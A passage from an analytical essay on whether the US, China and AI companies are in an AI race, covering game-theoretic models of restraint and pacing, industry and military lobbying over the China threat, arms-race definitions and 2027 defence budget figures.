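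Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would hold back if it trusted the other to, and that verification could be far from perfect. How sure each state must be depends on the payoffs. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and holding back against a racer 0, if one reads the second player's payoff first, as their argument requires. A state then does better to hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent sure that the other will. But they also imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if the United States builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. These leaders consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so they build. By the same arithmetic, they would hold back only if they were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold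 back too. The example leaves out the risk of war, which would lower that threshold. Still, the trust needed for restraint in a trust dilemma can range from very little to almost complete.

They also claim that the threshold falls as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens. This is true if nothing else changes. But suppose a more dangerous race cut the payoff for joint racing from 2 to 1 and the payoff for holding back against a racer from 0 to −2. The gap would widen, yet the threshold would rise from 67 to 75 per cent, because a side that wrongly trusted the other to hold back would lose more.

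### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before states would want to pause. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A racing state is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A pausing state that wins does so safely. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states.

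Their formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Above one of them, neither state would break a joint pause. Below the other, neither would leave a joint race. If the winner takes everything and the states are fairly sure how much capability superintelligence requires, the thresholds are as follows:

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Joint pause is stable if *C* is above | Joint race is stable if *C* is below |
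|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

For equal rivals, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable when a catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is twice as bad, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause. That threshold falls to 48 per cent at a ratio of 3 and 13 per cent at a ratio of 6.

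As the leader pulls ahead, the range shrinks, and it disappears when the leader has about a 79 per cent chance of winning. In the last row, at costs between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The laggard races even though it knows the leader is pausing, so more trust would not help. In this model, then, a race can be a trust dilemma only if the rivals are fairly close.

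A smaller prize makes a pause easier. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for equal rivals fall to 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see losing control as very harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence that a moratorium has become more likely. The polls are mostly about whether AI threatens humanity, while *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning. Governments may also have come to value winning more over the same years.

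### Racing and pacing over time

In both accounts, each state makes a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment and ask when they would slow down without government intervention. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month that the heads of several American AI companies endorsed pacing.

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Both firms are safe while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, they both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold,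 not on its current speed, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

Before a disaster, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Both firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

The comparison between racing and pacing is simplest if the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. Suppose that the firms start level and exactly at the threshold. If they pace, they advance at speed *g* and stay safe, and their profits grow at *g*(α − β). If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but they face the hazard λ from then on. As multiples of a firm's initial yearly profit, the two outcomes are worth

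joint pacing: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

joint racing: 1 / (*r* + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if its denominator is no larger. The discount rate cancels, leaving

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, they give up 0.05, so joint pacing is better for both when the hazard is at least 0.05 a year, which is roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster each year.

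This condition determines which joint outcome is worth more, and also whether pacing can be stable. A firm that abandons the threshold and races forever sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race and earns at least as much. If joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, either firm will therefore break away. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing can be an equilibrium if joint racing is worth less.

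Racing, however, stays stable well past this point. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't reduce the hazard by slowing down, because the rival pushes the frontier up anyway. A firm with a lead can, but it gives up (1 − *g*)α in growth from its own capability, and its rival does not slow down in return. Racing therefore stops being an equilibrium only when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. If α is 0.30 and β is 0.20, this upper cutoff is 0.15. With a discount rate of 0.15, the three regions look like this:

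| Hazard per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing only |

The second view describes the situation in the middle row, where each firm would be 30 per cent better off if both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. The middle region is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because firms that pace then give up less growth. If *g* is 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06.

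Under the pacing strategy, firms still race if safety is too far behind. At a hazard of 0.08, two evenly matched firms already above the threshold should pause only if safety will catch up within about 2.3 years. If it would take longer, they do better to keep racing and accept the danger. Firms that wait too long to show restraint may therefore keep racing however much they trust each other.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and that a disaster matters to a firm only because it ends the firm's profits. They note that pacing would be easier for firms that also cared about the harm to society.

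### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a delay *L*. Profits and danger also come only with deployment. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race unseen for that long and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. When the rival finds out, it can race too, but it can't close the gap because both firms are then moving at full speed.

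If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails with any delay, and if it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any delay. Between the two, pacing can last only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest such delay is 1.0 year at a hazard of 0.06 and 3.1 years at 0.08. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier models, could work inside companies and reveal their progress before deployment. A firm would then have less to gain by breaking away.

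A firm also needs its rivals to notice when it slows down. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can't start again. It finds that disaster is more likely when firms learn late that a rival has stopped, because each firm tries to outlast the other.

### Whether AI fits the trust dilemma

If a lead is valuable enough, a party will prefer racing alone to joint restraint, so it will not face a trust dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2024 argument of this kind by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He wrote that a state a few months behind might never catch up, so either side would be strongly tempted to break an arms-control agreement. The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a state that held back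 would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence could work only if the chance of disaster were well above 50 per cent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

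The reply is that a shared hazard can change the order of preference, because a disaster would destroy the winner too. In the post's model, the winner gains *W*, the loser loses the same amount, and with probability *q* the winner loses control and both sides lose *D*. If nobody builds superintelligence, both get 0. Racing alone is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* equals *W*, this threshold is 50 per cent, which is close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if *D* is nine times *W*, and to 1 per cent if *D* is 99 times *W*.

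This condition does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a side can't lose to a rival if both hold back or if it races alone. But the harm from losing does affect how much each side must trust the other before holding back. Suppose that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a probability of 20 per cent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks the other is at least 44 per cent likely to do so. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Aschenbrenner's fear of falling permanently behind is thus a reason to demand stronger assurance that the other side will hold back, but it doesn't make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

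Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that even a selfish party does not clearly benefit from going fast. She admits that this is hard to convey when the parties say they are racing and act like it. But their speed alone doesn't show which game they are in, since mutual racing is an equilibrium in both.

Much therefore depends on how the people in charge weigh victory against disaster. Most people would say the harm of extinction far outweighs the benefit of any victory, but a commenter on the post pointed out that rapid progress could determine whether a leader dies of old age or lives for a very long time. Such a leader might accept a risk that would be irrational for the country or the company.

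The two sides may also disagree about the danger, though Abraham and colleagues assume in their RAND model that both countries assess it alike. Suppose one side puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent. Both consider losing as bad as winning is good, and disaster nine times as bad as losing. The confident side gains by racing alone, so it races whatever the other does. The worried side would prefer joint restraint, but if it knows how its rival thinks, it will race as well. Better inspections would not help, because the worried side already predicts its rival correctly and the confident side does not want to hold back.

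## The view that companies and militaries share an interest in racing

In the models discussed so far, each country or company is a single player, and usually all the players would gain if the race stopped. But an American AI company and the American armed forces are not rivals, and both can benefit from a race that leaves the country poorer or less safe. If China seems about to overtake the United States, the armed forces have a better case for a larger budget, and companies have a better case for contracts, subsidies and light regulation. Each can cite the threat from China without consulting the other. The same could be true of Chinese companies and the Chinese armed forces, though nearly all the evidence comes from the United States.

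If this view is right, a credible promise of restraint from Beijing would not be enough to end the race. The promise would remove the danger that justifies the spending, so people whose income depends on that spending would have an incentive to doubt it.

### The military-industrial complex

The sociologist C. Wright Mills gave an early version of the argument in *The Power Elite* (1956). He thought that a small group at the top of the corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch made America's most important decisions. Its members had similar backgrounds, moved between one another's institutions and often shared interests. Mills believed that they sometimes coordinated explicitly, but he did not attribute their power to a conspiracy. In *The Media–Technology–Military Industrial Complex*, Schlosberg (2017) sees a similar idea in the phrase "military-industrial complex", which President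 Dwight Eisenhower made famous in 1961.

In *Eisenhower's Farewell Address* (1961), the president warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". Three and a half million people then worked in defence, and the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. The word "unsought" allows for influence that grows without anyone planning it. Eisenhower gave this warning even though he said the country needed its arms industry and expected the danger from a hostile ideology to last indefinitely.

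The anthropologist Roberto González extended the argument to technology companies in *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a 2024 report for the Costs of War project at Brown University. It cites an estimate that Microsoft won $13.5 billion in defence and intelligence awards from 2018 to 2022, Amazon $10.2 billion and Google's parent company, Alphabet, $4.3 billion, though secrecy makes the true total hard to know. The estimated awards come to less than 1 per cent of the three companies' combined revenue in those years. Companies of this size may want military work, but they do not depend on it as a specialised supplier does.

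Marshall (2026), in *A Violent Convergence*, puts more weight on investors. Venture capital funds profit when the young companies they invest in go public or find a buyer. By Marshall's count, the funds put at least $125 billion into military start-ups from 2020 to 2024, up from $43 billion in the previous four years. A successful consumer technology company could return ten or fifteen times the original investment, but a defence start-up usually returned only one or two times, because a few large contractors could buy it cheaply. Investors therefore wanted to "exit through the state", which meant helping a start-up win a big Pentagon contract and then selling shares or raising more money at a high valuation. Marshall argues that they first had to change how the Pentagon thought about weapons, and that they did so with white papers, lecture tours, podcasts and opinion pieces.

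As evidence, Marshall points to a white paper from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that called for cheap, modular production. Less than three years later, Pentagon officials were using much the same language. But they had also seen cheap drones used in Ukraine, and might have reached the same conclusion without the white paper. Marshall also attributes the turn to military work partly to the end of low interest rates in 2022, but the period of heavy investment in these figures begins in 2020, when rates were still low.

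### From one threat claim to the next

The mechanism begins when an official, an expert or an executive warns that a foreign rival is catching up, and legislators respond with more funding. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, as the journalist Yi-Ling Liu reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The money goes to suppliers such as Scale AI, which prepares data for AI systems and won a $249 million defence deal in 2022.

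Suppliers can then use their income and connections to support further warnings. In 2023 Scale's then chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Companies also fund research institutes and hire former officials. In 2021 twelve former national security officials wrote to Congress that new competition laws for technology companies would help foreign rivals. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by the industry or otherwise linked to it.

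Finally, the rival hears the warnings and sees the policies that follow. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls lead China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. That would give Washington a new reason for alarm. Liu reports a smaller effect. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of America's AI Action Plan, which announced a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is one person's remark, and the rival's response is the least documented part of the mechanism.

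A loop like this can amplify a threat without being strong enough to sustain a race. Suppose, using invented figures, that every extra $100 million of military AI spending leads, through lobbying, to another $30 million the next year. A foreign surprise that adds $100 million then leads to further increases of $30 million, $9 million and so on, which die out after adding about $143 million in total. But if the rival's reaction to each $100 million also prompts another $80 million of American spending, each $100 million leads to $110 million more, and spending keeps growing without another surprise. The view can explain a self-sustaining race only if something like the second case holds.

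### Whether the partners coordinate

Much of this conduct does not require the partners to form expectations about each other. A general can ask for a larger budget whatever companies do, and a company can ask for lighter regulation whatever the general does. Military investment is different. An investor who funds a weapons start-up loses money if the armed forces don't buy its products, and armed forces that plan around AI systems are in trouble if nobody builds them. With the investor's payoff first, the game might look like this:

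| | Armed forces plan to buy AI systems | Armed forces keep to older systems |
|---|---|---|
| Investor funds start-ups | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
| Investor stays out | 0, −1 | 0, 1 |

There are two equilibria, one in which the investor funds start-ups and the armed forces buy, and one in which neither happens. The investor should fund start-ups if it thinks the armed forces are more than 40 per cent likely to buy. A well-publicised foreign threat can raise that estimate for every investor at once, much as the mediator's suggestion in Schelling's experiment gave two strangers the same number to write down.

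When investors fund and the armed forces buy, the outcome is a coordination equilibrium in Lewis's sense, unlike joint racing between rivals. "Coordinate" therefore describes what a country's investors and armed forces do together better than it describes what rival companies or rival states do. The table omits taxpayers, who pay for the systems.

### How companies promoted a race with China

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines the industry's part in the narrative of a race with China. Liu's article for Transformer draws on the study and traces that narrative through advertisements, testimony, policy submissions, contracts, donations and government appointments.

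In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that his organisation needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told senators considering new rules that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2016 he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an effort to court the Chinese government. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to warn Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

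OpenAI's 2025 submission on the federal AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds a similar appeal to global competition in Google's submission. Some people shaping policy had also come from companies and investors with a stake in it. Michael Kratsios, one of President Trump's top technology appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

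This record shows that companies repeatedly cited the race when asking for things they wanted, though it can't establish what they privately believed, and Liu accepts that some were sincere. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has close links to Anthropic and has supported some of the think tanks in the story. Hashim is Transformer's editor.

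The effect of the lobbying is also hard to establish. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that when he brings up China, policymakers who had favoured regulating AI start talking about beating the Chinese, according to Responsible Statecraft. Hashim told the same outlet that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works". But Andreessen is not a neutral judge of his own persuasiveness, and lobbyists can keep using an argument that has little effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but he said he did so because it singled out the largest models without regard to how risky their uses were. The race argument alone cannot have determined chip export policy either, since Biden's officials cited it when they restricted exports and Trump's cited it when they relaxed the restrictions.

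In September 2026, several industry leaders changed their message. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump played down the idea the next day, saying he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins". Trump was evidently not just repeating what the heads of the leading AI companies told him. But he may have been listening to others in the industry, or have come to believe an argument some of those companies had made for years.

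### Elster's objection

Knowing who gained from the race does not explain why it happened, because a group can profit from something it did not cause. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster accused Marxists of overlooking this when they assumed that every institution in a capitalist society persists because it serves capitalism. If a policy hurt capitalists, Marxists could always say that it served capitalists' long-term interests. Critics of AI companies can make the same mistake. If they explain a company's pursuit of a military contract as self-interest and its request for regulation as subtler self-interest, nothing the company does could prove them wrong.

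Elster allowed explaining a pattern by its benefits if the explanation met five conditions. Here the pattern is that people keep making strong claims about the Chinese threat.

| Elster's condition | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| The pattern has a certain effect | Threat claims raise budgets or weaken regulation |
| The effect benefits some group | Suppliers and armed forces gain |
| Those who produce the pattern don't intend the effect | The people making the claims are not trying to raise budgets or weaken regulation |
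| The group does not recognise the effect, or does not see what causes it | Suppliers and armed forces don't realise that they owe their gains to the claims |
| The effect keeps the pattern going by way of the group | The gains lead suppliers or armed forces to do something that produces more claims |

Andreessen's conversations do not fit these conditions, because he knows what he gains by mentioning China. They are ordinary persuasion, which a historian can explain by showing what Andreessen intended. The feedback loop matters more for people without such an aim. An analyst might honestly fear China and work for an institute that military suppliers fund. If the suppliers don't renew their grants to institutes that reach calmer conclusions, alarmed analysts will eventually outnumber the others, even though no analyst has changed their mind or said anything they don't believe. This is a filtering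 process in Nozick's sense.

The New York Review of Books describes Elster as demanding an account of how such a result is "actually brought about by the choices individuals make". For AI, researchers would have to show that the money reached people who could support further threat claims, that those people used it to do so, and that there would have been fewer claims without it. They could compare an institute's publications before and after it gained or lost a military supplier's support. They could also compare suppliers that won contracts with similar ones that narrowly lost, to see whether the winners later issued more warnings. Scale AI and the defence software company Palantir both warned about China and both won contracts, but two winners are not enough to tell whether the contracts made a difference.

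### Whether they believe it

The main rival explanation is that officials and executives think the threat is real. Someone who fears China would ask for a larger military budget, hire people who share the fear and invest accordingly. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on winning the AI race. He soon started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He may have promoted the race for profit, but a sincere believer would have made the same investments.

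There is some direct evidence that officials believe the United States must stay ahead of China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes reporters who found Biden's senior officials "unusually blunt in private" about their determination to keep China from winning. Remarks to reporters are not fully private, but the officials' policies were consistent with them. Their chip controls cost American manufacturers sales, and several of the people who designed the controls had come from research institutes rather than arms companies. The Republican chair of the House committee on China argued for a decisive lead soon after prosecutors had announced a $2.5 billion chip-smuggling case, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. Alarm can also follow an actual Chinese advance. The Democratic leader in the Senate spoke of a "Sputnik moment" within days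 of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model release in January 2025, according to Liu and Widder (2026) in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*.

Belief and interest are hard to separate because beliefs spread. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests, among both executives and senators. The senators might have already believed this, or years of lobbying might have convinced them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some promoters of the race probably believe in it, while others may be exaggerating. They cite the political scientist Jack Snyder's work on earlier cases in which groups with inside information and a narrow interest in competitive policies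 overstated foreign threats.

The most informative cases are companies that could sell chips to China, because fear of China favors restricting those sales while profit favors allowing them. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei told an event that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has called the controls misguided. These positions match each company's commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers while AMD and Nvidia could supply them. However, three companies are a small sample, and some officials sincerely think that America wins if the world runs on its chips.

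Investors can also profit from a military build-up in either the United States or China without believing that either country has to win. Marshall notes that Goldman Sachs and the venture firm Sequoia Capital have financed Chinese companies with military applications, while Chinese investors have put large sums into American defence start-ups.

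## The view that there is no AI arms race

Rivalry, mutual expectations and shared interests are all offered as explanations for a race, but some writers argue that armed forces, at least, are not in one. In their view, AI does not fit the technical meaning of "arms race" because it is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of the money behind it comes from companies that hope to sell it to offices and households. American and Chinese forces may be adopting AI at the same time simply because it has become useful, just as banks and hospitals in both countries are adopting it. In that case they are responding to the same conditions, and either would carry on if the other stopped.

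This claim doesn't settle whether companies are racing one another. It also differs from the argument Katja Grace had already made in TIME in 2023, in "AI Is Not an Arms Race", that going fast may not benefit even a selfish party. Her argument would hold even if nobody spent much on weapons. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person considers sprinting because someone else might.

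### What counts as an arms race

Paul Scharre led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. His *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) takes its definition of an arms race from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace. Under this definition, two or more nations must increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their military competition rather than domestic forces. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and said that growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for an unusually rapid build-up.

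Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and interdependence, but that AI did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. A state that modernises its forces with a rival in mind is not in an arms race by this definition unless its spending also rises sharply.

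The 0.7 per cent figure shows that military AI spending was small, whereas Wallace's test measures growth in the whole defence budget. If a government spent 1 per cent of its defence budget on AI and quadrupled that amount in a year, leaving everything else alone, the whole budget would grow by 3 per cent, which Wallace would call normal. His test can therefore show that AI has not set off a general arms race, but it could miss a race confined to AI. The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as AI. The Pentagon's AI request for the following year was less than a sixth of Bloomberg's estimate.

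Wallace's condition about causes also excludes growth driven by domestic forces. If suppliers' interests and lobbying about the race with China drove military AI spending, it could grow very fast without being an arms race.

### The dangers Scharre accepts

Scharre nevertheless thinks the United States and China face a security dilemma over military AI, and he describes two ways it could leave both worse off.

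The first is speed. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made faster but worse decisions than people. Each side might automate more of its operations to keep up, until commanders could no longer control how a war escalated or ended. Automated trading has already caused "flash crashes" in financial markets, where regulators can halt trading, but no one can halt a war in the same way. Scharre is willing to call this an arms race in the biological sense, in which predator and prey keep adapting to each other and neither gets ahead.

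The second danger is that armed forces will skip tests to field a system before a rival does. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows that armed forces do cut tests under pressure, but the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival.

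Scharre denies that the build-up is large enough to be called an arms race, but he accepts that each side's choices could push the other into choices that neither wants. He therefore doesn't claim, as his title might suggest, that there is no escalation to explain.

### A contest over adoption

In an interview published in December 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre again said that AI was "clearly not an arms race". He cited a Bloomberg estimate from a couple of years earlier that AI made up about 1 per cent of US defence spending. He thought this share meant AI was not even a priority, despite what senior officials said, and that the real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter, a combat aircraft.

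Scharre called the contest an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race. He thought American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the US military was at least five years, and perhaps ten, behind the frontier in using AI. With a lag that long, a one-year lead makes no difference, and the advantage goes to whichever military finds better ways to use the AI available to both. The argument is weaker where adoption is fast. Scharre expects AI to change cyberwarfare much sooner than fighting on land or at sea, and a lead of a few months could matter more in cyberwarfare.

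The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries, which takes many ordinary engineers, has done more to help countries rise than inventing those technologies first. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools and mechanised production more widely and became the leading economic power. *Against racing to AGI* cites a 2023 study in which Ding and Allan Dafoe, also drawing on earlier general-purpose technologies, say they think it rather unlikely that anyone can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

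If Ding is right, a government gains little by rushing to be first. But governments may not believe him, and a mistaken belief in the value of being first can still cause a race. His cases are also technologies that took decades to spread. *Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether a country could get far enough ahead in AI for its lead to be decisive. It suggests that a lead of fifteen advances might be decisive even if no single advance is.

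People who compare AI to the atomic bomb usually assume that being first matters most. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy. Gibbons finds the comparison useful in one respect, which is that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can also make a decision that endangers millions of people. But a nuclear launch kills directly. Releasing a model to the public has no nuclear counterpart, and the harm comes later, when some of the model's many users turn it to malicious ends. A comparison of national arsenals would miss much of this danger, since a country can be harmed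 by a model that its own companies sell. Gibbons is not arguing that AI is less dangerous than people think, since she wants to give the US government more time to deal with such threats.

### When talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assess the dangers of the race narrative itself as well as those of an actual race, such as careless safety work and a greater chance of conflict. They saw some basis for the narrative, because research groups were competing for scarce talent and China had announced that it aimed for global leadership in AI. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites them, says that a race makes precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

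Others have since made the causal claim more bluntly. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a set of Cambridge essays warning that the arms-race framing can become self-fulfilling. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks cite critics who think this language produces self-reinforcing militarisation.

The warning is about what talk of an arms race may cause, whereas Scharre claims that military AI spending does not fit a definition of one. Someone can accept the warning while thinking that there is no race today but may be one in five years. Scharre himself accepts a version of it, since he advises governments not to talk of an AI arms race in case others respond by cutting corners.

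The warning holds only if the parties' choices depend on something that talk can change. In the earlier trust dilemma, a government holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose it is 75 per cent sure, and a year of speeches about winning the AI race lowers that to 60 per cent. The government now races, which gives its rival a new reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would have been racing already, whatever it expected its rival to do. Talk could also reinforce the loop of threat claims and budgets described earlier. If a race began because each side took the other's speeches as a sign of what it would do, that would be tacit coordination in the loose sense.

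The evidence that this has happened between the United States and China is thin. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more sceptical of the race itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as saying that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He says the actual race to AGI is mostly among American companies. Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke it. If they are right, nearly a decade of American talk about a race has not yet turned China into the rival that Americans described. That counts against a quick self-fulfilling effect, though a slow one remains possible.

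### Military budgets in 2026

Scharre's percentages predate the latest American budget proposal. For fiscal 2027 President Trump requested $1.5 trillion for defence, 44 per cent more than the year before according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Another MeriTalk article lists $58.5 billion of this for AI and joint command and control, most of it for a "sovereign AI arsenal". Breaking Defense (2026) reports a far steeper rise for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, which took over an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones.

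| US military spending | Amount | Share of defence budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and development, fiscal 2020 (estimate) | $5 billion | 0.7% |
| AI and joint command and control, fiscal 2027 (request) | $58.5 billion | 3.9% |
| Autonomous warfare group, fiscal 2026 | $0.2 billion | 0.02% |
| Autonomous warfare group, fiscal 2027 (request) | $54.6 billion | 3.6% |

Even on a cautious reading, AI now appears to be a priority. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of its November 2026 draft bill, lists $14 billion for the Joint Strike Fighter, about a quarter of the request for AI and command and control.

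However, the jump in the AI share may be smaller than it looks. Command and control includes systems that are not AI, and the $46 billion for the arsenal funds a multi-year effort. If the Pentagon spread that sum evenly over five years, the AI line would come to about 1.4 per cent of a $1.5 trillion budget. Much of the money is also uncertain. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that $350 billion of the total depends on reconciliation, a special procedure outside the yearly spending bills. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory Funding Overview* places $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy" in that part of the request, and only $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's money is in the base budget. Without the $350 billion, total defence spending would rise by roughly 10 per cent before inflation, near the bottom of Wallace's range for arms races.

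Fast American growth would meet only one of Wallace's conditions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China as a threat, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also cites low stocks of munitions, slow procurement and earlier budgets that failed to keep up with inflation. Some of these causes are domestic, and others have little to do with Chinese AI. China's spending would have to be speeding up as well. By official figures, its defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but short of an arms race. Many foreign analysts think the true total is larger, and China publishes no separate figure for military AI, so outsiders cannot apply the test to that spending.

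### Whether private investment counts

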